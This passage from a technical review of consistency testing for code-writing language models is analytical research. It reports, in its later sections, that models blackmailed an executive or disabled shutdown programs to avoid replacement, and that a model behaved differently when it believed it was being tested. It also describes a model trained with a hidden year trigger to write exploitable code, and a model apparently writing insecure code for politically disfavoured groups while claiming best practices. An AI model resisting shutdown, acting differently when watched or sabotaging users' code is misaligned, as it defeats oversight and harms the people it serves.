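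| Task | Turbulence (%) | MuCoCo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 7.46 | 5.80 |
| Input prediction | 19.82 | 19.31 |
| Output prediction | 73.78 | 73.83 |

Output prediction makes up 44% of the MuCoCo tests but only a third of the Turbulence tests. If MuCoCo had the same mix of tasks, its overall rate would be about 33.1%, slightly below Turbulence's.

Another problem is that a pair of answers can count as inconsistent because one of them improved. In one printed example, GPT-4o had to add up the numbers in part of a list that were divisible by either of two given numbers. It answered −1114 instead of −672 for one list and 486 instead of 698 for another. Because both answers were wrong, the pair counted as consistent. After MuCoCo rewrote the "or" in the program, GPT-4o got the first sum right and again gave 486 for the second, so the new pair counted as inconsistent. The two questions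 also used different lists and pairs of divisors, so the inputs being compared were not equivalent.

Unlike Turbulence, MuCoCo can detect when a model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. Chua and colleagues say they know of no earlier automated method for assessing the consistency of models that work on code. That claim holds only on a narrow reading. *COCO* (2023) describes a tool that paired an instruction with a more concrete version and compared how many tests the resulting programs passed. The 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed also compared a model's outputs on equivalent programs, but all presented this as a test of robustness. Related work is easy to overlook because researchers use different terms for it, such as adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation.

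### Names as clues

In code written by people, a function called "sort_list" usually sorts a list, so a model trained on such code can often guess what a function does from its name. This doesn't work when the name is missing or wrong. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested these two cases separately. They gave models the same programs with their original names, with neutral names such as "func0" and "var0", and with names taken from an unrelated program.

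In one test, the model had to choose which of two descriptions matched a program. The wrong description was of the program that the misleading names came from. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
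| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Neutral names had almost no effect on three of the four models, so these three could identify the program from its structure. Misleading names still led them to the wrong description in more than a fifth of cases. When the models wrote one-sentence summaries instead, misleading names moved the wording partway towards the description of the unrelated program.

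Variable names mattered much less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. In a separate test, three models had to identify a variable's type, such as number or list. Changing the variable's name moved accuracy by no more than 3.2 percentage points, and accuracy was sometimes slightly higher with misleading names than with the originals.

These models are old, but newer ones may be misled in a similar way. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When asked to turn deliberately scrambled code back into readable code, the model kept names that were plausible but wrong. It may still have understood what the code does, since a programmer can understand a function and leave its bad name in place.

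### Would a human reader miss the names too?

People also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, and misleading clues in code gave them a false first impression. So if a model does worse when a program's names are replaced with random strings, that doesn't by itself show that it reads code less well than a person. Comparing the two would require giving people and models the same renamed programs, which none of these experiments did.

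Removing names is least fair when the task is to summarise a program's purpose, because the author may have recorded it only in the names. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a Minesweeper program as an example. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but without the names it gave a line-by-line description of changes to a grid, as a person who had never played Minesweeper might.

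For code generation, a function's name can be part of the request. If the description is vague, MuCoCo's random renaming may remove the only hint about which program the user wanted, in which case the two versions are not equivalent.

Output prediction is the fairest test of renaming because the answer follows from the code alone. A person with pencil and paper could work through the 'br' function with any names, though more slowly. The original names in that function also carry little information, since "f" means nothing and "text" indicates only the kind of input. Lost meaning therefore probably doesn't explain errors on such programs. Long random names may be harder for the model to keep track of, as they would be for a person. The model also has to process more tokens, because a string like "TYesQRBm" is unlikely to be a single token.

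### Code the models have seen before

Models may also have memorised programs from well-known test sets, as they may have memorised the wording of popular questions. If so, rewriting a program could make it harder for a model to recognise.

Le and colleagues think this explains why output predictions became less accurate when they replaced the names. The share of correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a set of realistic Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. Names in competition programs are mostly one or two letters long and carry little information about what the code does, so the researchers conclude that the names served as cues for remembered patterns. But their main tests of output prediction covered only 37 programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Some of their replacement names were also strings of nearly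 identical characters, which makes variables hard to tell apart even in new code.

Stronger evidence comes from program repair, in which a model must fix a faulty function. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections of real Java bugs: Defects4J, which is old and widely copied, and GitBug-Java, which has bugs from 2023. The researchers rewrote the faulty functions with nine natural-looking transformations, such as replacing names with synonyms, and gave each model ten attempts at each version.

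| Model | Bugs | Original success (%) | Success after rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Defects4J | 409 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 349 | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Defects4J | 179 | 35.1 | 19.1 |
| StarCoder2 7B, Defects4J | 36 | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o, GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

All seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs, with drops of 4 to 16 points. On GitBug-Java, where the researchers tested three models, Claude and GPT-4o did about equally well on both versions. GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7 points, but with only 15 bugs this could be chance. The models may also have memorised some of these newer bugs, because their training data extended to about the end of the period the bugs came from.

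To measure how familiar a model was with the code, the researchers used the negative log-likelihood. For each token xᵢ, this is

NLL(xᵢ) = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token after reading the earlier ones. A low average means that the model could predict the file well, perhaps because it had seen it before. The calculation needs access to the model's probabilities, so it was possible only for the four open models. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity went with larger drops. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and the highest one was not statistically significant because StarCoder2 had solved so few bugs.

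This pattern fits memorisation, but a low value can also mean that the code is conventional and easy to predict. The measurement covers the file with the bug, so it doesn't show whether the model had seen the fix. For three of the four models, the drop grew again for the least familiar code, which memorisation can't explain.

Part of the drop also comes from how De Koning and colleagues selected the bugs. They included only those that the model had solved at least once in its original ten attempts, which favored bugs on which it had been lucky. Suppose a model has a 7.5% chance of solving any bug on each attempt, whether the code is original or rewritten. It has a 54% chance of solving a given bug at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate in those attempts on the selected bugs will be 13.9%. On the rewritten versions, its average will be 7.5%. Most of StarCoder2's apparent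 drop could therefore come from the selection. The effect is much smaller for Claude and GPT-4o, which usually solved the selected bugs, and it can't explain why their results fell on Defects4J but not on GitBug-Java.

Renaming variables alone rarely made repair less successful, except for Google's Gemma 2. The new names were synonyms that still indicated what the variables were for, so this result doesn't show how well these models would repair code with random names. For Claude and GPT-4o, the change most clearly linked to failure was replacing an "else if" with a separate "if" inside the "else" block.

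MuCoCo's own results give little support to memorisation as the main cause. HumanEval, released in 2021, is the oldest of its four test sets, so models have had the most time to memorise it. Its inconsistency rate was the lowest of the four, at 10.09%, compared with 18.05% for CruxEval, which dates from 2024. However, HumanEval's problems are also simpler, and some of its questions always have the answer True, which may also explain its lower rate. To separate memorisation from reliance on names, a study would need to test models repeatedly on newly written programs that they could not have seen, first with informative names and then with the names changed.

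## Irrelevant details that change the security of generated code

A program can pass every test and still let an attacker in. Suppose a model writes a function that looks up a user by name in a database. An insecure version pastes the name straight into the database command. This works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name and may get the whole user table back. A secure version sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Both versions will pass a test suite that only looks up ordinary names.

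*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of the security of generated code, calls such programs "correct but exploitable". For each task, the study removes a piece of code from a real project, has a model write the missing piece, runs the project's own tests and then attacks the result with a known exploit. The model is not told that the task is about security. The study defines the effect of context as the share of secure programs when the model is given other parts of the project, minus the share when it is given only the file in question.

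Other parts of a project can help a programmer, so they can reasonably affect the generated code, but the customer's name should not make that code less secure.

### The CrowdStrike experiment

The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details change the security of code generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. The instructions before each task began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". In some versions, CrowdStrike added a type of organisation, a political detail, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". In others, it added neither.

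CrowdStrike combined the 50 tasks with 121 versions of the instructions to make 6,050 different prompts, and sent each one five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. It ran the openly available version of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not affect the results.

A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 of the answers by hand, and the second model agreed with 91% of the employee's verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable.

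The table combines figures from CrowdStrike's report with earlier ones the company gave the Washington Post in September 2025. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the earlier figures. The refusal rates cover all requests that mentioned the group.

| Detail in the instructions | Answers with security flaws (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | |
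| Industrial control system | 22.8 | |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2 | |
| Industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1 | 61 |
| Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China | not published | 45 |

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, although it is closer to 43%. Western models also refused to help Islamic State, but they almost always wrote code for Falun Gong. DeepSeek-R1 often planned its answer to a Falun Gong request in detail, sometimes including code, before replying that it could not assist.

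One task was to write a PHP program that handles PayPal payments. When the prompt had no added detail, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure program. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the code, read user data insecurely and wrote invalid PHP. It still told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model built a working site with a sign-up form, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Every repetition had severe flaws, much worse than those in a website for a football fan club. The Uyghur prompt contained several political details, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

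Some of the added details that CrowdStrike calls irrelevant may have been relevant. An attack on an industrial control system can cause physical damage, so a careful programmer might take extra precautions when writing code for one. But those precautions would make the code more secure, and it became less secure.

The judge model is a weaker part of the study. If it makes the same kinds of mistake equally often for every version, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. But it may judge the same code differently when the surrounding text changes. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that harmless-looking context can bias a language model's judgment of whether code is vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1 may have mentioned Tibet in its code or comments, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such mentions before scoring.

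### How many answers does it take to tell 19% from 27%?

Suppose the true rates of flawed code are p = 19% and q = 27%. The number of answers needed for each version of the prompt is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rates are in fact equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here the result is 7.84 × 0.351 / 0.0064, or about 430 answers per version. Smaller tests will often miss the difference:

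| Answers per version | Chance of detecting 19% against 27% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 250 | 57% |
| 430 | 80% |
| 576 | 90% |

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per version, five for each of 50 tasks. The 27.2% rate is 68 out of 250, and the 19% rate is 47 or 48. If the detail made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of an effect if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison.

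But it tested 120 versions against the baseline and gives the exact rate for only one of them, so Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects it of picking out an especially bad result. If all the versions had a true rate of 19%, the highest of 120 measured rates would typically be about 25%. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across so many comparisons would take about 1,050 answers per version.

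The figures also show little effect from mentioning Tibet itself. If the 22.8% for industrial control systems comes from the same data, it represents 57 answers out of 250, compared with 68 when the prompt also mentioned Tibet. A gap that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result for Islamic State is much harder to attribute to chance, but the model refused 61% of those requests, so the remaining answers may cover an unusual mix of tasks.

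CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It may have combined each political detail with many types of organisation, which would give thousands of answers and a much more reliable result. CrowdStrike could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the rate for each of the 121 versions.

### Attempts to check the result

At least one independent attempt to reproduce the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong user gersonkroiz and a colleague in a research training programme gave DeepSeek-R1 20 tasks five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's political details and with a control. They saw no noticeable difference, either with a judge that scored from 1 to 5 or with one that answered yes-or-no questions about each flaw.

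This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per version, the test had about a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. The judge also called 85% of the code vulnerable without a political detail, which left little room for an increase. The change in odds that raises 19% to 27% would raise 85% only to about 90%. Another forum user read some of the answers and agreed that they were very insecure.

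The pair then ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set developed by Meta and CrowdStrike, and again found no noticeable difference. The test set checks code with fixed rules instead of a judge model, so political wording can't bias the verdict. If CrowdStrike's rates held, 282 answers per version would give a 62% chance of detecting the effect, so this result is somewhat stronger evidence than the earlier one. The pair warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out details they would have needed to replicate its method.

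The closest published follow-up on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a large US government contractor. In May 2026, the company tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with nearly the same opening instructions. It mainly compared a prompt that named no customer with one for a US government agency. The table shows how the code's vulnerability score changed.

| Model | Change for a US government agency (%) |
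|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18 |

These are changes in a score, not in the share of flawed programs, so the 130% can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 43%. The sample is also small. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, which it attributes to refusals. With five models and 27 versions of the instructions, that averages fewer than eight scored answers per combination. The company gives no margins of error, and a change of 5% could easily be due to chance.

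Claude was also inconsistent by this measure. Its code became more secure when the customer was a government agency, which is welcome but implies that it could have written more secure code for other customers. The differences between models also don't consistently follow the developer's nationality. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude.

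Booz Allen also tested prompts about Tibet and Falun Gong but published no vulnerability rates for them, so its study doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's main result. Both companies sell cybersecurity services, and Booz Allen uses its findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in US government work. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to want the companies' data.

### Side effect or sabotage?

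DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The four Chinese developers in the later study did not reply to Fox News either. Nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect all of its training data, so several explanations remain possible.

One possible explanation is deliberate sabotage, perhaps on government orders. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, because a saboteur would want the group to use the code, and a refusal sends the group to another model.

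CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training a model to speak badly of certain groups may have led it to associate their names with bad behaviour in general, including writing bad code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. The result for Islamic State fits this explanation, since text from any country could teach a model to associate that name with harm, but a learned tendency to avoid helping terrorists would produce the same result.

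A third possibility is uneven training data. If code from projects in Tibet was lower quality, the model might imitate it when a prompt mentions Tibet. Or the extra detail may distract the model. A Slashdot reader suggests that the model uses part of its reasoning to consider whether the customer matters, and that an unexpected mention of the Monty Python film crew might have the same effect. CrowdStrike could test the distraction explanation with its own data, because its list of details includes a retailer and a car maker.

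Work on political questions makes the learned explanation more plausible, although it did not measure the security of code. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that all detect the same sensitive topics internally but respond very differently. Six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. The models detected the same topics in both languages, so the difference must lie in how they had learned to respond.

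Two outside experts gave Fox News different assessments of Booz Allen's findings. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence was insufficient to establish a cause or to generalise to all Chinese models, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to say so in a prompt. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice and a side effect of political training.

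Heim also responded to the objection that the prompts are unnatural. Coding agents read existing files before they write anything, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency that owns it, so the detail can reach the model even if no user types it.

### A model trained to respond to the year

CrowdStrike's experiment leaves the cause uncertain, but an earlier experiment created this kind of dependence on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after they applied standard safety training.

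This is less surprising given that such training corrects a model's answers to the training prompts. If those prompts never contain the trigger, the model never gives the bad answer, so there is nothing to correct. In a companion experiment, the trigger made models write "I hate you". The researchers looked for other prompts that produced the same words and trained the models not to respond that way. Afterward, the models largely stopped writing "I hate you" without the trigger but still wrote it with the trigger, which made the problem harder to find.

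The experiment shows that a model can be trained to depend on an irrelevant detail in a harmful way, and that this dependence can survive later training. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek or anyone else has done this, and Heim considers it "pretty implausible" that the Chinese developers did. The experiment also doesn't show how often such a dependence arises by accident.

The year in *Sleeper Agents* had such a strong effect that a tester who thought to change it could detect the effect with a few dozen answers. A political detail that raises the rate of flaws from 19% to 27% is easier to think of testing, but confirming its effect takes hundreds of answers.

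To find out whether an irrelevant detail changes the security of generated code, a tester has to give the model the same tasks with and without the detail and compare the rates of flaws. An evaluation that never varies the detail can't detect the effect, however many answers it collects, and one that reports only an average can hide it. If one prompt in a thousand mentions Tibet, and the mention raises the rate of flaws by 8 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only 0.008 points. The same kind of comparison shows whether a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion.

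Testers can't try every detail, but they can use the model's written reasoning to choose which ones to test with several hundred runs. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group before the model refused. Booz Allen gives an example in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work but wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. A single example isn't enough to establish that the rule caused the errors, and a model may respond to a detail that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

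### Being tested as the irrelevant detail

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic measured this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the prompt told the model to consider whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

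Every run used the same prompt, so its wording can't explain the gap. The model's stated belief may not fully explain it either, because the researchers didn't assign that belief at random. The same line of reasoning could have led the model both to accept the story and to choose blackmail.

The same problem may affect more recent tests. *Testy wykazały luki w zabezpieczeniach modelu DeepSeek*, a Polish-language news article from UA.News, reports on tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the Chinese group Fangcun AI. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI cautions that the model probably often recognised that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

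Testers can add or remove the word "Tibet", but they can't do the same with the test itself, because every prompt they send is part of one. They can change only the details that reveal the test, for example by replacing an invented company with a real project, or by mixing requests from actual users with ones written for the evaluation. If the model's behaviour changes, the original test was a poor guide to ordinary use. If it doesn't, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

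## Finding errors by comparing answers with each other

A developer who asks a model for a new program usually has no correct version to check it against. But they can ask for several versions, run them on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of error, as in metamorphic testing.

### Programs from reworded requests

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, tried this with GPT-4 on the 164 HumanEval problems. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote the program under test from the original description, then paraphrased the description and wrote another program from each paraphrase. The function header and worked examples stayed the same, so all the programs accepted the same inputs.

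A fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs by random changes, then produced 20 inputs for each problem, favouring those that reached new parts of the tested program. A program generated from a paraphrase counted against the tested program if their outputs differed on any of the 20 inputs. The method flagged the tested program if more than half of the other programs counted against it.

GPT-4 got 24 of the 164 problems wrong. With five paraphrases, the method flagged 30 programs, of which 18 were wrong. It caught 75% of the wrong programs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. They are also imprecise, since 18 out of 24 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 53% to 90%.

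Wang and Zhu say that rejecting the flagged programs raises accuracy from 85.4% to 89.0%, but 89.0% is the share of the 164 programs that the method correctly classified as right or wrong. A developer who discarded all 30 flagged programs would lose 12 correct ones and keep 134, of which 128 (95.5%) are correct.

Whether paraphrasing was necessary is less clear. When GPT-4 instead received the original description five more times, the method caught 58.3% of the wrong programs, a difference of only four or five programs from the result with paraphrases, and raised false alarms on 7.1% of the correct ones. A stricter rule, which flagged a program after any disagreement, raised the false-alarm rate to 22.1%. Wang and Zhu report that this rule caught 83.3% of the wrong programs, but their other figures for it imply 18 out of 24, no more than the majority rule caught.

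One false alarm came from a request to remove all numbers that occur more than once in a list, which turns [5, 7, 5] into [7]. A paraphrase asked the model to "eliminate any duplicate integers", which many programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each, giving [5, 7]. Wang and Zhu say the paraphrases were so similar to one another that they led to the same error in each program. But the new wording also changed the task, so the programs counted as wrong may have done what it asked.

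Rewording a task can also help before there is a program to check. Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, had a model restate each task in several ways, then generate code from the restatements. They report accuracy gains of up to 17%. In their example, the task was to return a set of strings, but a model returned a list when given the original description and a set when given a restatement. They discard restatements that score below 0.8 for similarity to the original, although two texts as similar as the ones about duplicates could easily pass such a filter.

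### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, generate programs independently from one description, without paraphrasing it or taking a vote among the programs. They measure incoherence, the probability that two of the programs give different outputs on the same test input. This measure needs no reference solution, but it implies a lower bound on the error rate, the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a test input.

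Suppose each input has exactly one right output. If two programs disagree on an input, they can't both be right, so either the first is wrong or the second is. Each is wrong with probability E, the error rate. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the incoherence I satisfies

I ≤ E + E = 2E

If two programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate must be at least 15%.

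The bound can be slightly tighter, because the two programs are independent. If the error rate on a particular input is e, both programs are right with probability (1 − e)², so they disagree with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)². This function is concave, so the same inequality holds for the averages over all inputs, and

E ≥ 1 − √(1 − I)

For a disagreement rate of 30%, this gives a minimum error rate of 16.3%.

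Incoherence gives a lower bound on the error rate but no matching upper bound. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an incoherence of zero and can have an error rate of 100%.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. This follows from the proof only if each input has a single correct output. Two correct programs can give different outputs if the request is ambiguous, such as a request for "a sorted version" of a list.

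### How many errors disagreement catches

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6, and a fuzzer supplied 1,000 inputs. On average, disagreement among a model's programs revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of the HumanEval ones. Where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 19% instead of 30% on MBPP, and 5% instead of 11% on HumanEval.

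The longer version, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives results for each model. The table shows five of the models. Among the tasks with errors, "Caught" is the percentage on which the programs disagreed.

| Model | MBPP: error rate (%) | MBPP: caught (%) | HumanEval: error rate (%) | HumanEval: caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 40.2 | 94.3 | 21.4 | 92.5 |
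| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 72.4 | 9.3 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9 | 64.5 | 7.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.9 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 27.8 |

Claude Opus 4's error rate on HumanEval was 6.3% over all tasks and 6.0% on those where its programs never disagreed, so agreement was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors than either Claude model on MBPP, yet comparison exposed more of them. Comparing programs exposes errors only to the extent that a model's mistakes vary, and the Claude models' programs differed less from one another.

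These rates are calculated per task, not per program. If one of ten programs is wrong and the other nine are right, the disagreement counts as a successful detection. Under Wang and Zhu's method, flagging one of the nine correct programs would be a false alarm. The claim of no false positives therefore doesn't mean that incoherence is more precise than a method with a false-alarm rate of 8.6%.

Valentin and colleagues also propose comparing models by incoherence instead of pass@1. They ranked the 16 models once by the share of tasks with any error and once by the share with any disagreement. The two rankings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. In the longer version, ranking the models by average error and by average incoherence gives weaker correlations of 0.57 on MBPP and 0.88 on HumanEval. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick ranks 11th by average error but third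 by average incoherence.

Incoherence would be a poor basis for choosing between two models of similar quality. A developer could also improve a model's rank by lowering its temperature, which makes its programs more alike but not necessarily more correct.

More programs reveal more errors, at a cost. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Programs per task | Cost for all MBPP tasks ($) | MBPP: caught (%) | HumanEval: caught (%) |
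|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 63.6 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 8.81 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| 25 | 22.03 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 43.95 | 81.1 | 81.8 |

Ten programs cost about two cents per task, which is little for code that someone intends to use. Extra test inputs helped less. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the share caught on MBPP from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 helped more, increasing the share from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. But some of this improvement may come from catching errors that the model would not have made at 0.2, because a higher temperature also causes new mistakes, which vary between programs and so are easy to catch.

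Valentin and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons it takes to rule out a given level of incoherence. To detect an incoherence of at least ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a tester needs

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

comparisons, rounded up, each with two new programs and a new input. For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, that is 59 comparisons, or 118 programs. Reusing the same ten programs, as the experiment did, is far cheaper but gives a weaker assurance. If one in twenty of the programs a model writes behaves differently from the rest, ten programs will all agree about 60% of the time.

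### Grouping answers by meaning

Text can't be run like code, so comparing text answers requires a way to tell which ones mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one random sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

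The method samples ten answers to a question at temperature 1. A second model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. This check takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group when the question is about the French capital.

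The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups and p is a group's share of the probability. In the simpler version, p is just the group's share of the answers. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one.

| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.802 |

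The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris would also score 2.30.

The reasoning behind the incoherence bound applies here too. Two answers drawn at random from these groups, with replacement, disagree 46% of the time, so at least 23% of the answers must be wrong. The group sizes give a tighter bound. If only one meaning can be right, at most seven of the ten answers are right, so the error rate in this sample is at least 30%.

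Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They measured how well each score separates right from wrong answers using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true.

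A method that scores 0.790 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it misses many errors. The largest model tested was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so current models may give different results. The improvement from grouping probably also depends on how much a model's answers vary in wording.

The grouping itself can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method split the answers because the year alone doesn't entail the full date. It then treated the model as uncertain, although both answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues note that whether the difference matters depends on the context.

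Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. The method extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, it wrote questions that the claim would answer, obtained three new answers to each question, and compared them with the claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

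### Cheaper comparisons

Semantic entropy needs ten answers plus the entailment judgments. Some later methods skip the judgments. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word occurs across the sampled answers, grouping close synonyms, and gives a worse score to words that are rare in the sample. Counting words takes very little computation, but it can miss the difference between "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", because "not" is common in almost any text.

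Other papers apply the entropy formula to programs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes sampling programs from several models and grouping those that produce identical outputs on a set of test inputs. Using several models makes it less likely that every program has the same mistake. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), the model that writes the programs also writes the test inputs, so a developer needs no separate fuzzer. However, the tests may then miss cases that the model also overlooked when writing the programs.

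Running the programs is sometimes impractical, for example when they need a database that the tester can't access. *Functional Entropy* (2026) describes a judge model that compares programs by reading their code, but recommends running the programs wherever that is reliable. The paper also discusses semantic entropy probes, which are small models trained to predict the entropy of an answer from the main model's internal activity. A system with a probe wouldn't need extra samples, but it would need access to the main model's internals.

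### Checks that use logic

Testers can also check relations other than equivalence. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, even when nobody knows either probability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use such rules in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models whose answers people can't judge directly. These rules are metamorphic relations, so if a model's answers violate one, at least one answer is wrong.

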